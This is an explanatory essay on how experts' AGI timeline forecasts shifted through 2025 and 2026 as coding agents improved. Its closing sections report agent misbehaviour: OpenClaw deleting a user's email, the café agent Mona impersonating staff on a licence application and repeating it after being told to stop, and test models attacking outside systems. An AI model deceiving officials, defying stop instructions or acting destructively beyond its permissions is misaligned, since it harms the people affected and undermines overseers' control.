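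Two months later Karpathy was writing about agents very differently. In November he still wrote 80% of his code by hand, but by December agents were writing 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). In a February 2026 comment that the developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

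Karpathy's reversal was smaller than it sounded. According to The Decoder's headline, he called agents useless in October, but he had actually called the programming agents impressive. Willison (2025) noted the day after the interview came out that Karpathy was using an unusually demanding definition of an agent. In January 2026, Karpathy still compared the models to sloppy junior developers who make subtle conceptual mistakes. His new enthusiasm doesn't contradict the ten-year estimate, because an agent can write most of a programmer's code without being able to do the job of an employee. He seems to have underestimated how soon programming agents would change his own job.

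### Forecasts that moved later

Metaculus forecasts are the broadest evidence that timelines lengthened. At the start of 2025, its forecasters expected strong AGI in July 2031, and about a year later they expected it in November 2033, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours attributed the change to several discoveries, only some of which involved agents failing.

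Many people in the industry had hoped that training the new reasoning models on mathematics and programming would also make them good at tasks that are harder to check, but the models still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company said that this had lengthened his timeline, because it ruled out one route to very fast progress. He was right to adjust his forecast, because something specific he had expected hadn't happened.

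Another reason was cost. More than two thirds of the new models' improvement seemed to come from giving them longer to think, which costs money every time someone asks a question. 80,000 Hours thought companies couldn't repeat such an increase without far more computer chips. This worry was sensible, but in July 2026 the organisation's podcast host, Rob Wiblin (2026), partly withdrew it in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* after an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that AI still cost only about 3% as much as a person doing the same task, even as the tasks got longer.

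Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research explained his change of mind in the most detail. In January 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029. In August he lowered this to about 15%, and his estimate for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

He based this mainly on the length of tasks agents could complete, and their public failures had little to do with it. He had thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible, which might have given agents an eight-hour task horizon by August, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. For full automation by 2029, he thought agents would probably have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. Horizons would then have to double every 96 days. He expected them to double about every 170 days, so he gave agents a 25% chance of reaching that milestone. Even if they did, he expected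 AI to need more than another year to take over all of research engineering, and longer still for the rest of AI research.

Moving from 25% to 15% means treating the year's evidence as about half as likely if automation is coming by 2029 as if it isn't. That seems reasonable, because progress that year was fast but slower than the most rapid scenarios required. Greenblatt also recognised that steady progress was a reason to trust the trend for longer. This raised his probability for 2033, but not by enough to cancel the fall. When a reader suggested that he was making too much of GPT-5, the reply in the comments on Redwood Research (2025) was that most of the update came from the rest of the year.

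In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, also moved its forecasts to later dates. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026), one of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, said in July that he expected AI to match top experts at nearly all mental work in 2033. By November, he expected this in 2035. He attributed the July figure to corrections to the group's forecasting model and to "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. The November figure came from early results of a new forecasting model. Of these reasons, only downlift involved disappointing AI, so failed agents were not the main cause of the later dates.

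### What changed over the winter

Programmers changed their minds quickly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Wiblin recalls that over December, tens of thousands of them reported that they could finally leave an agent alone with a substantial project. Max Woolf, a sceptic of coding agents, came round after testing them on increasingly ambitious projects, and Willison recommended his account. Newman noticed the change early. His *Hyperproductivity* (2025), published three months after his gloomy post on GPT-5, described teams whose productivity with agents seemed to grow every week. By spring 2026 he was building his own software with AI, which he discussed with the host of The Cognitive Revolution in *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve* (Labenz). His August complaint was about real-world work, not programming, so none of this contradicted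 it.

Wiblin found no breakthrough on the supposed obstacles, such as models' inability to learn on the job. His explanation is that models became less likely to make a mistake at each step of a long task, until delegating the task was quicker than doing it oneself. Willison similarly wrote in January 2026 that incremental improvements had taken the models across "an invisible capability line".

A modest improvement in an agent's success rate can make it worth using. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20. If the agent fails, she does the job herself. With an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, she spends 62 minutes on average, so she is better off without it. With one that succeeds 40% of the time, she spends 56 minutes. Someone who asks only whether agents are worth using will therefore see no change for years and then a sudden one, even if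 progress is steady.

80,000 Hours made a similar point in February 2026 and thought the industry had probably overreacted to both October's disappointments and the winter's successes. People who judge the trend by how useful the latest agent feels can overestimate or underestimate it.

### Forecasts that moved back

Greenblatt revised his forecast again in early 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), he raised it from 15% to just under 30%, or about 26% on a stricter definition. This returned it roughly to its January 2025 level. Opus 4.5 had exceeded his expectations, and so had its successor, Opus 4.6, released less than three months later.

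He had also run his own trials. On two large programming projects, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work after he spent an hour or two writing instructions. The work was easy to check, so the agents could write tests and keep correcting their mistakes. He had expected horizons on tasks like these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought they were about 20 times as long. But when he asked agents to improve an AI system that people had already refined, they made only between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them. He thought this judgement was improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities.

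The AI Futures Project moved in the same direction in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so good that the company using it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Both of the group's forecasters now thought that METR's horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Daniel Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That last change is harder to defend, because judging a model by how impressive it seems could be as unreliable as judging another by how silly it looked.

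In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again and estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. But some earlier caution seemed justified. Lifland had expected a superhuman programmer in 2030, later than the December 2028 date from the group's original model, because he suspected the model had mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

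Ajeya Cotra revised her forecast soonest. On 14 January 2026 she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best measured task horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she added some time in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra called her forecasts for programming "much too conservative" and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

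Opus 4.6 came out with ten months left in the year. From 12 hours, the horizon would reach about 32 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every seven months, and about 68 if it doubled every four. Both are above her original median. Her new guess of 100 hours was higher still, partly because she suspected that very long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks. If so, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. She thought this probably wouldn't work fully, since people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it. METR's software tasks are too short to test whether her new guess was right.

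| Forecaster | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | 15% (August 2025) | just under 30% (early 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Median date for an automated coder | late 2029 (about January 2026) | mid-2028 (about April 2026) |
| Lifland | Median date for an automated coder | early 2032 (about January 2026) | mid-2030 (about April 2026) |
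| Cotra | Longest task horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours (January 2026) | over 100 hours (March 2026) |

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, with no people needed, by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her in January that this seemed a bit high. In March she thought it was about right, and wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that for the first time she could see no solid trend that would rule out such automation by then.

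### Which of them were mistaken

Cotra's January forecast was too low, but not because failed agents had reassured her. She started from the measured trend, allowed for faster growth, and was still surprised. Greenblatt's August forecast was also well reasoned, and events haven't refuted it, since a 15% chance of automation by 2029 and a 30% chance are both consistent with it happening or not. By his own account, he misjudged how well agents would do on easily checked programming. Both gave numbers and reasons, which made the surprise easy to notice and correct for within months.

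The weakest inference of 2025 was that GPT-5 showed AI progress had more or less stopped. 80,000 Hours reports that this story circulated mostly among journalists and academics, who also argued that AI was basically useless. But METR's August figure for GPT-5 was in line with the trend, and Newman, though disappointed with agents, saw no sign of a slowdown. Anyone who lengthened their timeline by many years because of GPT-5's reception was falsely reassured in this report's sense, because the evidence against doing so was already public. However, 80,000 Hours doesn't name anyone who did this, and some of the people who told the story may have thought AI useless all along.

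Marcus's claim that language models will never support reliable agents rests mainly on an older theory of what such models lack, so it has to be judged on that theory. The bad agents of 2025 can't rule out every later model, any more than AutoGPT could. Even the sceptics' timelines had become short by historical standards. Helen Toner, in an article cited by 80,000 Hours, points out that Marcus and Yann LeCun had come to expect human-level AI in about ten years, after once thinking it was decades away if it was coming at all.

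### Work outside programming

The sceptics still have good evidence on work that is hard to check. In July 2026, Wiblin reviewed several tests that come closer to a real job than METR's do. In a simulated vending-machine business that starts with $500, the best models finished with about $1,000 in 2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The test's designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. On AA-Briefcase, a new test in which each task represents a month of office work, the best model did everything asked only about 3% of the time.

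Andon Labs, which had worked with Anthropic on the 2025 shop, later put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent, Mona, hired two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband. It also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, which left the café with none to sell. In two months the café took in $10,378, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Most new cafés fail under human owners too, so the losses alone are weak evidence that the agents managed badly, but neither agent planned much for the long term.

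These agents are much better than the one that promised to wear a blazer while delivering chocolate milk. Wiblin describes the change as from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". Newman's judgement that capable real-world agents were years away still looked reasonable eleven months after he made it, and so did Newport's complaint about work outside programming. Wiblin doesn't know of any test that can show whether agents are improving more slowly at messy work than at programming, which he considers one of the most important open questions for AI timelines. On the whole, the evidence of 2026 shortened his timeline by about a year.

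### OpenClaw and agents that can do damage

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, went viral in early 2026. Like AutoGPT, it excited enthusiasts who wanted an assistant that would act for them, and it was often unreliable. The main difference was that people gave OpenClaw access to accounts they depended on, and it deleted one user's email. AutoGPT mostly had access to a search engine and a folder of text files, and it usually got stuck before it could break anything.

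This sort of accident may have become more likely because agents became more reliable than AutoGPT. People don't leave an agent in charge of their inbox if it fails at almost everything. But an agent that works well enough to be trusted can still do damage. If it takes 20 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying something, the chance of at least one destructive action over 100 days is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

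One reader of Newport's essay, commenting anonymously, had broadly agreed with him and "was not scared" before OpenClaw, but now felt that the threat was tangible. OpenClaw's competence frightened this reader, who thought engineers had begun to work out how to make AI do more than chat. A single comment can't show how common the experience was, but it is a rare case of someone saying outright that they had felt safe while agents seemed not to work.

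Mona's worst behaviour was impersonating an employee of Andon Labs while applying for an alcohol licence. When staff found out and told it to stop, it tried again under a different employee's name. An agent that can't run a café profitably can evidently still deceive an official if it has an email account and a reason to contact one.

More capable agents also caused trouble in 2026. In July, an AI model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing attacked a real software project outside the test. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some time after Wiblin recorded his review on 3 July. Both attacks took skill, unlike the OpenClaw incident, which required only a mistake and permission to delete.
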